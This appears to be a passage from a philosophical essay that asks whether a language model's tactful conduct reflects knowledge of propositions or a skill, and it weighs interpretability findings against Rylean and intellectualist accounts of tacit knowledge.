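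An intellectualist can cite this result as evidence. The model was trained only to state principles, yet its conduct improved, and the improvement depended on representations of the kind it uses to state things. This is better evidence than the correlation Kutasov and colleagues found between recalling a constitution and behaving well, because Gurnee and colleagues intervened on the suspected cause.

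This does not yet show that the model acted on a known proposition. The worry about nutrients applies to removing a representation, since the words might have kept the model generally careful without specifying what it should do. "Honest" is also not a proposition, since it could be part of the thought that one should be honest here or the thought that an honest answer would do too much harm. The method mostly finds concepts that correspond to single tokens, and no single token means that bereaved people should set the pace.

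A Rylean can instead describe the training as an improvement in skill. By practising reflection, the model may have learned to bring the right maxim to mind when it is needed, which the stupid chess player can't do. The model then had to apply the maxim to its situation, but it could probably do that before the training.

The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, report that Anthropic's work evolved partly in response to their questions, so it received some outside scrutiny. The question of consciousness in their title is a separate issue. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether models have experiences, and a marker of what a model can report doesn't depend on one.

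### A known proposition or the basis of a skill?

Suppose the test shows that a single component underlies all the advice about illness that a model trained on examples gives. An intellectualist would like to say that this component is the model's knowledge that illness calls for an explanation, not an apology.

Evans would have disagreed. He thought tacit knowledge of a language was a different kind of state from ordinary belief, because it serves only speaking and understanding and doesn't combine with the person's other beliefs. Wright illustrated the point with a rat that avoids a food that once made it sick. The rat only avoids the food, whereas a person who believed it was poisonous could also warn their family, poison an enemy or take small doses to build up resistance, depending on what else they believed and wanted.

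*Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* goes further and concludes that what Evans and Davies describe isn't any form of knowledge. Their account explains why one theory fits a speaker's internal causes better than another, but fitting a theory in this way doesn't give the speaker its concepts or a reason to believe it. Budding acknowledges this dispute but sets it aside, because she is interested in explaining and changing what models do. So even if she is right that language models have tacit knowledge in Davies's sense, an intellectualist still has to argue that it is knowledge of propositions.

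Waights Hickman, in *(Implicit) Knowledge, reasons, and semantic understanding*, defends a view of language that intellectualists might prefer. She argues that speakers' competence consists partly in implicit knowledge of semantic facts and principles, and that this knowledge is still available to them as reasons. If moral competence worked the same way, a tactful person could draw on their principle in thought even if they had never put it into words.

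Researchers could use Wright's example of the rat to look for such a principle in a model. After altering the component for illness, they could test the model's advice and also ask it to predict whether a character in a story will take offence at a missing apology, judge a letter someone else has written, or write dialogue for a man pretending to be sorry. The component would resemble the rat's aversion if the alteration affected only the advice, but it would be much more like a belief if the alteration changed all these answers in ways that made sense together.

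The J-space is a promising place to look for tacit principles, because Gurnee and colleagues found that many different processes in the model can use its contents. But the model can probably state a principle in the J-space at least in part, which makes it a poor example of tacit knowledge. A principle outside the J-space would be a better example, but it may be less available for other purposes and so look less like a belief. This difficulty for the intellectualist isn't decisive, since a representation could serve several purposes without the model being ready to put it into words.

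A follower of Ryle could accept that a component has many uses and still deny that it is a known proposition. Good balance helps a person skate and climb ladders, but nobody concludes that balance is knowledge of a proposition. An intellectualist can answer that balance doesn't combine with beliefs to produce new conclusions, whereas the altered component would do so when the model predicted that a character would take offence. This is a good answer, and a wide range of sensible changes should make the intellectualist's description more plausible. But Ryle thought that drawing conclusions was itself something people know how to do, so he could count these uses as further skills. And as with Stanley and Krakauer's claim about skill, showing that good advice *depends* on the component wouldn't show that knowing how to give it *consists* in knowing a proposition.

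A failed search would be just as hard to interpret, because Stanley and Williamson's account is neutral about mechanisms. Drayson's *The psychology of implicit knowledge* describes a chess program that, according to Daniel Dennett, knows to get its queen out early. On one view, the program doesn't represent this knowledge anywhere, because it is built into how the program processes the game. If an intellectualist counts this as knowing a proposition, the absence of a shared component in a tactful model is no objection to their view. But they would then expect tacit knowledge in models with and without such components, so finding a shared component would give their view little support.
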